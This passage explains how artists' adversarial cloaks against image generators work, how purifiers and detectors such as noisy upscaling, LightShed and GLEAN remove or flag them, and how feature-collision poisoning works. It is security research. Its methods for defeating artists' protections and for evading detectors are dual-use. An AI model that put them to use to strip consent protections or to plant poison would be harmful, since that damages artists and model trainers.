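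### What the cloaks do to the generator

A cloak can attack either the image encoder F of a latent diffusion model or its *denoiser*, which works on compressed images. During training, the denoiser receives a compressed image with random noise added and learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, describe how Glaze attacks the encoder:

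1. Glaze uses CLIP's features to rank 50 styles by their distance from the artist's pictures. It picks one at random from the third quarter of the ranking, so the style is clearly different but not the most distant.
2. An image generator repaints each picture x in that style, which gives a second picture s.
3. Glaze searches for the perturbation δ with the same kind of formula as Nightshade, with s in place of the picture of a cat.

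A cloaked Munch still looks like a Munch, but its features might resemble those of a Van Gogh, so the generator learns the wrong style.

Mist also attacks the encoder. It moves the features of every picture towards those of one unrelated target image, and it limits the change to each pixel instead of using LPIPS.

Anti-DreamBooth attacks the denoiser. If ε is the noise added to a compressed picture and ε̂ is the denoiser's guess, the poisoner looks for the perturbation δ that maximizes the average of ‖ε − ε̂‖². A perturbation that only raises the original denoiser's error stops working once the trainer fine-tunes the denoiser, because fine-tuning lowers this error. Anti-DreamBooth therefore alternates between fine-tuning a surrogate and adjusting the perturbation to raise the surrogate's error again. The EM method for unlearnable images alternates in the same way, but adjusts the perturbation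 to lower the error. Anti-DreamBooth takes 29 minutes per picture, compared with 18 seconds for Mist. It was designed to prevent faked photographs of real people, but it also works against style copying.

### Three cloaks and four countermeasures

Hönig and colleagues tested all three cloaks on the work of five historical artists (Dürer, Mucha, Munch, Hopper and Anna Ostroumova-Lebedeva) and five contemporary artists whose styles the generator could not already imitate. They cloaked 18 pictures per artist, applied one countermeasure or none, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the resulting images. They used each fine-tuned model to generate images from ten prompts, such as a shoe or an astronaut riding a horse.

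Five raters, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, compared each picture with one from a model fine-tuned on the same artist's unprotected work. They chose the picture with higher quality and, separately, the one that fitted the artist's style better. If a countermeasure removes the cloak completely and does no harm, raters should choose its picture about half the time. The table gives the percentage of votes for the model trained on cloaked pictures, with quality before the slash and style after it.

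| Countermeasure | Anti-DreamBooth | Glaze | Mist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 / 21.8 | 22.2 / 30.8 | 9.0 / 19.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 20.6 / 31.2 | 29.6 / 35.4 | 21.0 / 35.4 |
| DiffPure | 26.6 / 31.0 | 32.0 / 37.6 | 35.8 / 37.4 |
| IMPRESS++ | 32.2 / 28.6 | 35.4 / 27.8 | 37.4 / 31.6 |
| Noisy upscaling | 45.0 / 44.0 | 39.4 / 41.6 | 42.8 / 44.2 |
| Best of the four | 56.6 / 52.4 | 56.6 / 51.2 | 62.0 / 53.4 |

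Noisy upscaling did best against every cloak on both questions. It fell just short of 50%, and since each figure is based on 500 votes, the shortfall is probably not due to chance, at least for Glaze. Hönig and colleagues describe the results of their best methods as indistinguishable, on average, from copies of unprotected art, which is a slight overstatement for noisy upscaling alone.

The last row uses the picture that the raters judged most successful of the four for each prompt. A trainer could also try several methods and keep the best picture, but part of the gain may be luck. If the same five votes were used both to choose a picture and to score it, four methods that each matched the baseline would reach about 72% in this row. A score above 50% here therefore doesn't mean that the cloak is gone.

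Hönig and colleagues used lay people as raters because most of the artists they approached did not want to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. Artists might notice differences that these raters missed, but lay people are among the customers an artist could lose to a copy.

### A different fine-tuning script

Even without a countermeasure, Glaze was weaker than its designers had reported. In their evaluation, copying failed for 4% of unprotected images and succeeded for 6% of cloaked ones. A cloaked copy can beat an unprotected one only if the cloaked copy succeeds or the unprotected one fails, so those results imply a score of at most 10% on the measure in the table. The actual scores without a countermeasure were 22.2% for quality and 30.8% for style.

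Hönig and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the fine-tuning script. They used a standard Hugging Face script, while the Glaze team's script used another library, other settings, and Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the Glaze paper named version 2.1. On the same cloaked pictures by one contemporary artist, Glaze worked against the Glaze team's script but much less well against the standard one. The standard script also copied unprotected art better.

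Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 share the same image encoder, so the trainer had not changed the feature extractor that Glaze targets. The cloak moved the pictures' features just as far as before. The difference was in how the generator learned from those features. So even if a poisoner knows the exact target extractor, settings that only the trainer controls can weaken the poison.

### How the countermeasures work

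*Gaussian noise* is the simplest method. The trainer adds an independent random number to every pixel value, which takes about a seventh of a second per picture. This raised the scores by 5 to 16 points, although the cloak is still there afterwards. The noise would not help at all on a linear extractor, for the same reason that a random ramp doesn't, so any benefit must come from the encoder's non-linearity.

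*Noisy upscaling* adds noise to a picture and then enlarges it with the Stable Diffusion Upscaler, a diffusion model that fills in plausible detail. The upscaler's developers trained it on pictures with added Gaussian noise, and it takes the noise level as an input, so it can remove noise of a stated strength. Adding noise alone leaves the cloak in place, and upscaling alone leaves it largely in place. After both steps, neither the noise nor the cloak was visible.

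The Glaze team had tested a very similar filter, JPEG compression followed by the same upscaler, and reported that Glaze withstood it. Hönig and colleagues found that the upscaler magnified the flaws that JPEG compression introduces. Those flaws are mostly edges and ripples along a grid of 8-by-8-pixel blocks. They look more like detail than like independent noise, so an upscaler that has learned to discount noise will probably sharpen them as if they were part of the picture.

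A calculation suggests that anyone who knew the cloak's pattern could still find it easily after noise is added. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the cloak shifts each of a picture's 786,432 values by the full 8/255, or about 0.031. Multiplying each change by the sign of the cloak's shift and adding the results gives about 24,700 from the cloak. Noise with a typical size of 0.1, the strength Hönig and colleagues used, contributes only about 0.1 × √786,432, or 89.

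The upscaler reconstructs the most likely image based on what images usually look like, without any information about the cloak's pattern. It removes noise, along with a faint pattern that resembles noise more than brushwork. If this is how upscaling removes cloaks, a cloak that resembled ordinary image detail should survive.

*DiffPure*, which Wu and colleagues also tried against mislabelled images, mixes the picture x with noise ε,

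x_t = √α · x + √(1−α) · ε

and then runs a diffusion model's usual denoising from x_t back to a clean picture. The closer α is to zero, the more of the cloak disappears, and the more of the picture the model has to make up. Hönig and colleagues used SDXL at a strength of 0.2, which means starting about a fifth of the way to pure noise. The Mist team had claimed that Mist withstands DiffPure, but had tested it with an older model that worked at low resolution.

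DiffPure scored 4 to 18 points lower than noisy upscaling. One likely reason is that the upscaler uses the noisy image throughout the process, while DiffPure's model uses it only as a starting point.

*IMPRESS++* is an extension of IMPRESS, a purification method that Cao and colleagues designed against style cloaks. IMPRESS relies on the decoder D, which turns compressed pictures back into ordinary ones. An ordinary picture comes through compression and decoding almost unchanged. A cloaked one doesn't, because its features belong to another style. IMPRESS therefore searches close to the cloaked picture for a picture x′ with

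D(F(x′)) ≈ x′

The artist's original is also close to the cloaked picture and meets this condition, so the search should end somewhere near it. Hönig and colleagues add Gaussian noise before the search and two more steps after fine-tuning. One of these uses an invented word that stands for the look of the cloaked pictures. With ε̂(P) for the denoiser's guess under the prompt P, and N for the invented word, the generator uses

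(1+w) · ε̂(P) − w · ε̂(N)

which pushes the result away from that look, more strongly for a larger w. Finally, they run DiffPure on the generated pictures.

IMPRESS++ is the only one of the four methods that needs access to the inside of the generator, and the extra effort gained little. It raised quality by 13 to 28 points but improved style much less. Against Glaze, it scored three points lower on style than no countermeasure. Its last step repaints the generated picture, which may remove some of the artist's style along with the flaws.

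### Whether the picture survives

The reply in the Hackaday thread was that a picture filtered heavily enough to remove the poison would fail the feature extractor too. Hönig and colleagues tested whether noisy upscaling degrades unprotected art. They upscaled two original pictures from each of six artists this way and asked raters to compare the results with the untreated originals. Raters preferred the quality of the treated picture 50% of the time and its style 48.3% of the time.

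With only twelve pictures, a modest loss could have gone unnoticed, but the fine-tuning results limit how large it can be. Damage from the upscaler and remnants of the cloak together left the trainer's results 5 to 11 points from the ideal 50%. So the commenter's reply is wrong for these cloaks and this generator. Unlike the blur in the four-pixel example, an upscaler can replace the detail it loses with detail that is nearly as useful for training.

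Protection varied by artist, and an artist has no way to check in advance how well a cloak will work. Against Mist, noisy upscaling scored between 12% and 66% on quality. The lowest score was for a contemporary artist whose style the generator copied badly even from unprotected pictures, and Hönig and colleagues see a link between the two. That can't be the whole explanation, because raters compared the cloaked version with those same poor copies and still preferred the poor copies nearly nine times out of ten.

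### Replies from the makers of cloaks

When Cao and colleagues published IMPRESS, the Glaze team objected that the evaluation relied on automatic scores instead of human raters, and that the purification had little effect for artists not already well represented in the generator's training data. The new study used human raters throughout, which answers the first objection.

Its figures for individual artists give the second some support. Averaged over the three cloaks and both questions, IMPRESS++ scored 38.6% for the historical artists and 25.7% for the contemporary ones. But the gap was similar without any countermeasure (24.7% and 13.6%), so IMPRESS++ improved the trainer's results by 12 to 14 points in both groups. With noisy upscaling, the two groups scored about the same, at 42.2% for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary ones.

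The newer versions, Glaze 2.0 and Mist v2, added more visible perturbations. Noisy upscaling still removed them, although Hönig and colleagues checked this on only one artist and without raters. After they told the Glaze team about their results, the team released Glaze 2.1, which targets these particular methods. Hönig and colleagues give no results for Glaze 2.1, but they point out that it can't protect pictures already posted with an older cloak, because a trainer may have saved copies. The trainer can also choose a filter after seeing the cloak.

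A more general answer is to make the cloak look like part of the picture. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *BlurGuard*, found that existing cloaks add far more energy at high frequencies than natural pictures have. A cloak can thus be invisible to people and still obvious to a purifier. Their method blurs the cloak, but not the picture, and it works in three steps:

1. A segmentation model divides the picture x into regions, such as an animal and the grass behind it.
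2. The method finds a blur strength σ for each region by adding blurred random noise to the picture and adjusting the strengths until the frequencies of the whole look natural again. It measures the mismatch as the largest value, over all frequency bands, of |log(energy with the cloak / energy without it)|.
3. With these strengths fixed, it searches for the δ that disturbs the encoder most after blurring, and penalises the same mismatch.

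For example, if a cloak doubles the energy in the finest band, the mismatch is at least log 2, or about 0.69, however faint the cloak looks. Highly textured regions can hide a sharper cloak than smooth regions can.

Kim and colleagues tested this mainly on image editing, where a generator changes an existing picture according to a prompt. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to edit 80 photographs with and without a cloak, and compared the two sets of results by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A higher FID means the cloak disrupted the editing more. They then applied seven purifiers, including JPEG compression, noisy upscaling, IMPRESS and DiffPure, and for each picture counted only the one that weakened the cloak most. PhotoGuard, AdvDM and SDS are other cloaks against diffusion models.

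| Cloak | FID before purification | FID after the strongest purifier | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlurGuard | 116.2 | 107.9 | 92.9% |
| SDS | 189.0 | 91.5 | 48.4% |
| PhotoGuard | 202.0 | 92.2 | 45.6% |
| Mist | 233.7 | 91.0 | 38.9% |
| AdvDM | 255.6 | 98.3 | 38.5% |

The last column overstates BlurGuard's advantage. BlurGuard kept 92.9% of its effect partly because that effect was smaller to begin with, and after purification it was only about 10% ahead of AdvDM. The blur clearly matters, though. When Kim and colleagues removed it but kept the frequency penalty, the FID after purification fell to 65.9.

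BlurGuard lost its lead on artworks. Kim and colleagues taught a generator the styles of five artists from the 2024 study by *textual inversion*, which learns a new word for a style without changing the generator's weights. After purification, the FID, which is higher when a cloak protects better, was 181.9 for BlurGuard, 194.0 for Mist and 169.8 for Glaze. A poisoner might still prefer BlurGuard to Mist because it was much less visible, with an LPIPS of 0.15 compared with 0.24. Blurring also strengthened other cloaks. In the editing test, adding it to Mist's attack raised the FID after purification from 91.0 to 137.9.

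These are automatic scores, which the Glaze team objected to in the case of IMPRESS. All seven purifiers also predate BlurGuard, and a trainer who knew about BlurGuard could look for a purifier that doesn't depend on high frequencies.

### Asking an image model to clean the picture

The methods so far need some technical skill. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) instead gave each protected picture to an ordinary image-editing model with a prompt such as "Denoise the image". They used four open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o, without adapting any of them to the protection.

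Mist is the only style cloak among the six schemes tested. UnGANable is meant to stop people from altering faces, SIREN lets an artist trace a generator that trained on marked pictures, and PRC, VINE and Tree-Ring are watermarks. The table gives results for one model per scheme, and its last column is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of the cleaned picture. At 20 decibels the typical pixel error is a tenth of the full range, and at 40 decibels it is a hundredth.

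| Scheme | What the figures count | Before cleaning | After cleaning | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable | Faces the attacker can reconstruct | 0% | 77.8% (Stable Diffusion 3) | 31.5 |
| PRC | Watermarks detected | 100% | 25.8% (FLUX) | 28.0 |
| SIREN | Tests that trace the training pictures | 100% | 1.6% (FLUX) | 28.9 |
| Mist | Copies with the right style in CLIP's top three | 1.3% | 74.6% (FLUX) | 19.6 |
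| Tree-Ring | Watermarks detected | 100% | 68.1% (GPT-4o) | not given |
| VINE | Watermarks detected | 100% | 87.8% (FLUX) | 26.6 |

Gaussian blurring alone restored 63% of the UnGANable faces, so part of that result doesn't require a generative model. The same blurring had no effect on PRC or VINE.

For the Mist test, Pleimling and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on 19 cleaned Van Gogh paintings. INSIGHT, an earlier method guided by photographs of the cloaked pictures, reached 48.2% on the same measure. Without a score for the unprotected paintings, it is hard to tell how close 74.6% comes to full recovery. CLIP ranked the right style first for only 4.1% of the copies.

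Cleaning moved the paintings further from the originals, pixel by pixel, than the cloak had. The cleaned paintings' PSNR of 19.6 decibels corresponds to an error of about 27 levels out of 255, compared with about 13 levels for the cloaked paintings at 25.9 decibels. Yet BRISQUE, an automatic quality score that needs no original for comparison, improved from 33.2 to 21.2 (lower is better), and the generator learned the style better. FLUX had in effect repainted the pictures, which would be a serious loss for someone who wanted the originals back but not for a trainer who wants the style.

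Pleimling and colleagues also asked people to judge Mist, this time with photographs of cats and textual inversion. Raters compared pairs of generated cats, one from untouched photographs and one from cloaked photographs that had been either cleaned or left as they were. The cat from untouched photographs looked more realistic in 85% of pairs when the cloaked photographs had been cleaned with noisy upscaling, but in only 18% when GPT-4o had cleaned them. So GPT-4o's cleaned photographs led to more realistic-looking cats than the untouched photographs did.

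The noisy upscaling result seems to contradict the 2024 study, but the photographs were only 256 by 256 pixels and the upscaler's settings were different. The test also provides little evidence about removing Mist. With no cleaning, the clean version looked more realistic in 44% of pairs, so Mist had caused visible noise but hardly any other harm.

Cloaks meant to prevent editing sometimes have the same weakness. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) reports tests of several cloaks on photographs and artworks. Edits to the cloaked pictures usually still matched the prompt. The trainer would not need a filter in those cases.

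*PREEMPT*, a benchmark from October 2026, finds more protection. AdvDM, Mist, PhotoGuard and a fourth cloak, SDST, all still disrupted editing after the routine changes that pictures undergo when people share them. This is compatible with the purification results, since an ordinary image transformation doesn't rebuild the picture the way an upscaler or FLUX does.

The choice of purification model also matters. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) describes purifying images with a different model from the one the poisoner used to compute the cloak. Across six cloaks, this raised the PSNR of later edits by 3 to 6 decibels and lowered their FID by 50% to 70%. A cloak that transferred well to the purifier's extractor might disturb the cleaning too, so weak transfer helps the trainer in cleaning the images as well as in training on them.

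VINE withstood cleaning best of the six schemes that Pleimling and colleagues studied. It places its watermark in low frequencies, which image models tend to preserve, much as BlurGuard does with its cloak. But most of the watermark lay along the edges of the picture, and cropping away 0.7% of the picture and enlarging the rest to the original size cut the detection rate to 6.6%. Tree-Ring also lost much of its strength to cropping. Neither weakness is a reason to avoid low frequencies as such, and Pleimling and colleagues recommend them for future cloaks.

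They also tested an adaptive poisoner who includes the cleaning model in the search for the perturbation. Cleaning still worked on 14 of 17 pictures with UnGANable and on every picture with SIREN. The search seemed to fail, because its objective stopped improving after four steps. Wu and colleagues had succeeded with the same strategy against JPEG compression, for which they had a smooth approximation. A large diffusion model that redraws the whole picture is much harder to account for, but two failed attempts, one of them on 17 pictures, don't prove that a better search would fail.

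## LightShed, a detector trained on the poisoning tools

Trainers apply noisy upscaling and the other purifiers to every picture because they don't know which ones are cloaked. A detector would let them deal with only the perturbed ones. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that takes advantage of how easy the poisoning tools are to get. Anyone who can run Glaze or Nightshade can make enough examples of their perturbations to train a network.

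### Learning the perturbation from pairs

The method has four steps:

1. The trainer runs a poisoning tool on clean pictures. Each clean picture x now has a perturbed partner x+δ, and subtracting one from the other gives δ exactly.
2. The trainer uses these pairs to train an *autoencoder*, a network that squeezes its input into a short code and builds an output from that code. An ordinary autoencoder reproduces the picture, but this one has to output the perturbation alone.
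3. Given a new picture, the network outputs an estimate δ̂ of the perturbation. The trainer computes the *Shannon entropy* of δ̂, which measures how varied its values are, and flags the picture if the entropy exceeds a threshold.
4. To clean a flagged picture, the trainer subtracts δ̂ from it.

In its simplest form, training would look for the network A that minimises the average of

‖A(x+δ) − δ‖² + ‖A(x)‖²

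The first term rewards the network for reproducing the perturbation, and the second for outputting nothing when the picture is clean. LightShed's own training uses more complex terms.

The usual entropy formula is H = −Σ P(v) log₂ P(v), where P(v) is the share of the output's values that equal v. An output of all zeros has an entropy of 0, and one of half zeros and half ones has an entropy of 1. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) gives LightShed's default threshold as about 0.07. An output with only two values exceeds that threshold once the rarer value makes up a little under 1% of it. So the network has to output almost all zeros for a clean picture to be classified as clean.

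Descriptions of LightShed call perturbations "low-entropy" because they are simpler and more regular than the pictures under them, so a network can learn to reproduce them. This is consistent with the rule that flags high entropy, because the threshold is for comparing the network's output with a blank one, not with a picture.

Subtracting the poison can work where a linear filter can't. In the four-pixel example, subtracting (2, 2, −2, −2) removes the poison's 8 from extractor B's output and leaves the picture's 80. But four pixels are too few to show what should be subtracted, because (102, 102, 58, 58) could just as well be a clean picture. A real picture has hundreds of thousands of values, and if a poisoning tool leaves recognisable marks across them, those marks can help the network estimate the poison.

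### The results on Nightshade

Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones. The best filters that Nightshade's designers tried detected 47%, with a 10% false positive rate.

The gap most likely comes from the detector's feature extractor. CLIP's extractor barely responds to Nightshade's perturbation, but LightShed's encoder was trained on the perturbations themselves, so the poison doesn't have to transfer to it to be detected. LightShed's recall therefore doesn't depend on which extractor the trainer's generator uses. LightShed would also flag images whose poison would not have harmed that generator.

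At 99.98% recall, a poisoner can't make up for the images the detector catches by uploading more. Getting 100 poisoned images past it would require uploading 100/(1 − 0.9998), or 500,000, while most concepts in LAION-Aesthetic have fewer than 240,000 images. This calculation assumes that the poisoner uploads the tool's output unchanged.

Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed also works against Glaze and other cloaks, and that a single trained model can recognise perturbations made by different techniques.

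### How many false alarms a perfect score allows

A detector that raises no false alarms in a test may still have a false positive rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n clean images is (1−p)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when p is 3/n. Any rate below that could easily go unnoticed. After 1,000 clean images without a false alarm, the rate could still be 0.3%, which would remove 1.8 million clean images from a collection of 600 million.

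If the recall of 99.98% is a simple share of a single test set, that set must contain at least 4,000 poisoned images, because one miss among 3,000 would give 99.97%. If it contained as many clean images as poisoned ones, the false positive rate could be up to 0.075%.

The table applies this to a collection of 600 million images, 0.1% of them poisoned, and assumes that the detector finds all the poison.

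| Clean images tested without a false alarm | Highest plausible false positive rate | Clean images lost | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.8 million | 25% |
| 4,000 | 0.075% | 450,000 | 57% |
| 27,000 | 0.011% | 67,000 | 90% |

These are worst cases, and even the result in the first row is far better than those of the older filters. On the same collection, a filter with 47% recall and a 10% false positive rate would flag 282,000 poisoned images and about 60 million clean ones, a precision of about 0.5%.

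The calculation also assumes that the clean test images resemble the ones the trainer will scrape. If the scraped images include a kind that the test left out, the true rate could be higher than in any row of the table. An experiment with artificial noise suggests that noisy images may be one such kind.

### Why a network can find the perturbation

Martin and colleagues at the University of California, Davis obtained a trained copy of LightShed and examined how it responds to protected pictures. They made four versions of each of nine artworks: one clean, one treated with Glaze, one with Nightshade, and one with Nightshade and then Glaze.

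The LightShed paper first compared the features that the detector's encoder computes. The four versions of each artwork stayed close together. Within each group, the clean and Nightshade versions separated, while the Glazed version overlapped with the one treated with Nightshade and then Glaze. The encoder is meant to discard what a picture shows, but the grouping by artwork suggests that it does so only in part.

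The second and third layers of LightShed's encoder reacted most strongly to the perturbations, while many channels in the fourth and fifth hardly reacted at all. Early and middle layers usually respond to edges and textures, and later ones to larger structures, so LightShed probably detects a kind of texture.

Martin and colleagues' frequency analysis suggests why that texture is predictable. A picture with strong edges or shading in certain directions has most of its energy along matching directions in the frequency spectrum. Glaze and Nightshade changed the energy mainly along those directions, whereas random noise would have changed it evenly in all directions. They conclude that the perturbations follow the structure of the picture, which keeps them hard to see but also gives a network a pattern to learn.

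Another experiment by Martin and colleagues is weaker evidence than they suggest that the perturbation is tied to the picture's content. They blacked out one square of the clean picture at a time, measured the average difference from the perturbed picture, and mapped the results. The maps followed the shapes and shading of the objects. But blacking out a square makes the difference there equal to the square's own brightness, which might be 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the perturbation is closer to 0.03. The maps would therefore follow the shading even if the perturbation were pure noise. They acknowledge that lighting dominates the maps for smooth objects.

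### Glaze, Nightshade and plain noise

The same study gives detection rates of 93.8% for Nightshade, 50.0% for Glaze and 100% for the two together. The December 2025 version presents these as rates for protected images, but the numbers in its table don't fit that reading, which would mean that LightShed misses half of all Glazed art.

The experiment applied six kinds of noise to a single clean picture, through six masks with different patterns, at eight strengths. This produced 288 test images, 48 for each kind of noise. The table breaks down the results by noise, mask and strength, and each breakdown adds up to the same 174 detections, so the Glaze and Nightshade figures are part of this experiment. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Training-Time Image Protection in Diffusion Models*, a later version of the study by Martin, Chan and Ma, confirms this by describing the rates as results for perturbations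 taken from the tools and combined with masks.

| Noise laid over the picture | Flagged, out of 48 | Average entropy of LightShed's output |
|---|---|---|
| Nightshade, then Glaze | 48 | 2.460 |
| Nightshade | 45 | 1.271 |
| Gaussian noise | 37 | 2.418 |
| Glaze | 24 | 0.908 |
| Gaussian noise, enlarged 2× | 20 | 0.164 |
| Gaussian noise, enlarged 4× | 0 | 0.002 |

Martin and colleagues attribute the lower rate for Glaze to its design, which aims to disguise a style while changing the image as little as possible. Weak overlays probably account for many of the misses, since LightShed flagged 30.6% of images at the lowest strength and 72.2% at medium strengths, across all kinds of noise. Half of the Glaze images stayed below the threshold of 0.07, so the other half must have averaged at least 1.7 for the overall average to reach 0.908. LightShed's output was either nearly blank or far above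 the threshold, as one would expect if masks and low strengths had hidden the cloak in some images and left it visible in others.

The table supports ranking Nightshade as easier to detect than Glaze when the perturbations are weakened, but it can't be used to estimate what share of real Glazed artworks LightShed would catch. The ranking is also less certain because both versions of the study contradict the table elsewhere, placing Glaze-derived noise among the most detectable kinds.

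The row for Gaussian noise matters more to a trainer, because LightShed flagged 37 of 48 images that contained random noise but no poison. Photographs taken in dim light and scans of old prints are also noisy, so a trainer would want to test the detector on such pictures before discarding anything. If LightShed flagged 1% of the clean pictures in the 600-million collection because of noise, 6 million of them would be discarded, and its precision would fall to about 9%.

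Martin and colleagues say LightShed missed noise enlarged fourfold because it wasn't trained on such noise. That can't be the whole reason, since LightShed usually flagged plain Gaussian noise, which is neither Glaze nor Nightshade. Enlarging noise turns single-pixel specks into soft blobs, so LightShed seems to respond mainly to fine-grained change. A poisoner might escape it with a coarser perturbation, such as BlurGuard's, although nobody has reported testing this.

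In the later version, Martin and colleagues built a less regular perturbation that varied at random from picture to picture, with fine noise in detailed areas and coarse noise in flat ones. LightShed still detected it, more often than it detected Glaze's perturbation but less often than Nightshade's. Martin and colleagues limit their conclusions to detectors that, like LightShed, work by reconstructing the perturbation.

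### What the detector depends on

LightShed needs examples of poisoned images, so the trainer must be able to run the poisoning tool. This is easy in principle for Glaze and Nightshade, which have been downloaded over 8.8 million times combined, according to the LightShed team's summary. If a poisoner never releases their code, the trainer can't generate examples with it, but could try to imitate the method from published papers.

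Producing enough examples can still be slow. Kim and Woo (2024), in *GLEAN*, trained a similar network on images processed with Glaze, which runs only as a desktop program for Windows and Mac. They estimated that Glazing a large collection of human-made artworks would take four to seven months on a single graphics card, so they used AI-generated pictures instead.

A new release of a poisoning tool may leave different marks, in which case the trainer has to make new pairs and retrain the detector. Pictures already posted with an old version keep the old marks. Kim and Woo's training data included several versions of Glaze, including 2.1, which was meant to resist noisy upscaling.

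The marks also depend on the surrogate extractor, because the search for δ changes the pixels that most affect that extractor's features. A poisoner who ran the same search on another surrogate might produce a texture that LightShed was not trained on. However, the poison could also transfer less well if the new surrogate resembles the trainer's extractor less.

An adaptive poisoner with a copy of the detector could go further and penalise its output during the search:

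‖F(x+δ) − F(a)‖² + β · ‖A(x+δ)‖²

where a is the anchor image and β sets how much the poisoner cares about staying hidden. When Wu and colleagues added a comparable term against an alignment filter, the share of mislabelled images it found fell from 100% to 6%. LightShed may hold up better, since it looks for the perturbation itself, but a perfect score on unmodified Nightshade images says little about a poisoner who is trying to evade it.

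Such a poisoner would first need the detector. *Lightshed Artifact* (2025) is the public record of the code and model, but the team releases the files only to users it approves for research. This makes evasion harder, but it also limits independent checks of the 99.98% figure and keeps the detector from artists who might want to test their own pictures.

### How well subtraction cleans a picture

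Detecting a perturbation is easier than removing it. The network only has to output something other than a blank to detect one, but to clean the image its output has to match the perturbation closely, because any error δ − δ̂ remains in the picture.

GLEAN is a useful comparison because it only cleans images. Kim and Woo trained it on 100,000 Glazed pictures to output the cloak. They trained a second network to distinguish these outputs from real cloaks, which pushed the first to produce more accurate cloaks. Part of GLEAN analyses the frequencies of the whole picture, because Glaze often leaves regular ripples in flat areas of colour.

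The researchers then used GLEAN to clean historical artworks and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion separately on the original, cloaked and cleaned versions. Twenty volunteers compared the three imitations of each artist. The PSNR columns measure how close the training pictures were to the originals, and the last three columns give the share of the volunteers' choices that went to each imitation.

| Artist | PSNR, cloaked | PSNR, cleaned | Chose original | Chose cloaked | Chose cleaned |
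|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doré | 31.56 | 34.71 | 44% | 20% | 36% |
| Rembrandt | 35.43 | 37.43 | 41% | 16% | 43% |
| Van Gogh | 32.65 | 33.98 | 51% | 9% | 40% |

Of the choices that went to either the original or the cleaned version, 44% to 51% went to the cleaned one. GLEAN achieved this while leaving most of the pixel error in place. Its gain of 3.15 decibels for Doré lowered the typical error by about 30%, and its gain for Van Gogh lowered it by only 14%. Either the part it removed had produced most of the cloak's effect, or removing even a little was enough to disrupt the match with the false style. The result is encouraging for a trainer but not conclusive, because the test used twenty volunteers and three artists, all famous enough for the generator to have learned their styles already.

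GLEAN's output sometimes included wrinkles or brush marks from the artwork, which subtraction then removed along with the cloak. Kim and Woo have seen no effect on the imitations so far but regard this as a possible weakness. GLEAN changed unprotected pictures very little. Kim and Woo tested it only on Glaze cloaks.

The best outside evidence on how well LightShed cleans images is unfavourable. Pleimling and colleagues, who share an author with the LightShed team, also tested that team's trained model on Mist-cloaked photographs of cats. On every question about quality and how well the image matched the description, raters preferred the cats generated from untouched photographs to those generated from LightShed's cleaned ones in more than 85% of pairs. They conclude that LightShed fails to remove Mist effectively.

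The cleaning may have caused more of the damage than the cloak. Mist alone had barely reduced how well the cats matched the description, so most of the loss on those questions probably came from the subtraction. Unfamiliar subjects are an unlikely cause, because the photographs came from LAION-Aesthetic, which LightShed had also used.

This is consistent with Foerster and colleagues' report that LightShed removed Nightshade's poison effectively, but a trainer can't assume that a good detector for one tool will also clean pictures from another. In a separate comparison, raters judged cats from photographs cleaned by GPT-4o a better fit than cats from photographs cleaned by LightShed or noisy upscaling in 87% to 100% of pairs. A trainer could use LightShed to find the perturbed pictures and another method to clean them.

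### Excluding a picture or cleaning it

Nightshade's designers respond to detectors by arguing that an image dropped from training is a success for the artist. This holds for an artist who wants only to be left out, since the poison has in effect worked as an opt-out mark that the trainer has a reason to respect. But a poisoner who wants the generator to draw cats when someone asks for dogs fails completely if the poisoned images are excluded.

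After cleaning, the poison does no damage and the trainer still learns from the picture. Foerster is referring to this outcome when she warns, in a University of Cambridge statement, that creatives "are still at risk".

Whether a trainer should exclude flagged pictures or clean them depends mostly on how many pictures are at stake. In a collection of 600 million with 0.1% poison, excluding every flagged picture does little harm, even with a million false alarms, unless the excluded pictures are concentrated in rare subjects. Exclusion also requires only detection, the part of LightShed with the strongest results. A trainer who wants to copy one artist may have only twenty pictures, all cloaked, and excluding them would leave nothing to train on. That trainer has to clean them, and barely needs a detector, because it is easy to clean all twenty and compare the results with and without cleaning.

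Excluding poisoned images also removes more training data as more artists use the tools. If a trainer had to drop half of the pictures on an art site because they carried Nightshade, the trainer would have a stronger reason to invest in cleaning them or to pay the artists for unperturbed copies.

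## Looking for outliers in feature space

LightShed has to learn from pictures that the poisoning tool has altered. A trainer who doesn't know the tool can instead compare the collected pictures and look for outliers in their features. This kind of detector needs its own feature extractor, and some extractors don't detect the poison.

### Why the poison ends up among the wrong pictures

Feature collision, the attack in the hook and fish example, leaves an unusually clear trace. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, the poisoner starts from a picture b of a dog and a picture t of a fish, and looks for the picture x that minimises

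‖F(x) − F(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

This is the earlier feature-collision formula with the weight on the other term. The search alternates between changing the pixels in the direction that reduces the feature distance fastest and pulling each pixel part of the way back toward its value in the dog image. If the step size times β is 0.25, a pixel that starts at its dog-image value of 100 and rises to 110 in the first step goes back to 108 in the second.

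The search stopped after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if the poison's features came within 3 units of the fish's. No two training pictures were closer together than that. A poison that came within 3 units was therefore surrounded by fish in feature space, although its label was "dog".

With a frozen extractor, attacks using one such poison succeeded on all 1,099 target pictures, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.2% on average. The last layer had 2,048 weights for 1,801 training pictures, so it could fit every picture, including the poison. Fitting the poison rotated the boundary between dogs and fish by an average of 23 degrees.

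When the trainer retrained the whole network on a single poison, the early layers changed until the poison's features were back among those of pictures with the same label, while the decision boundary hardly moved. A detector that uses the retrained extractor could therefore miss a poison that was obvious before retraining.
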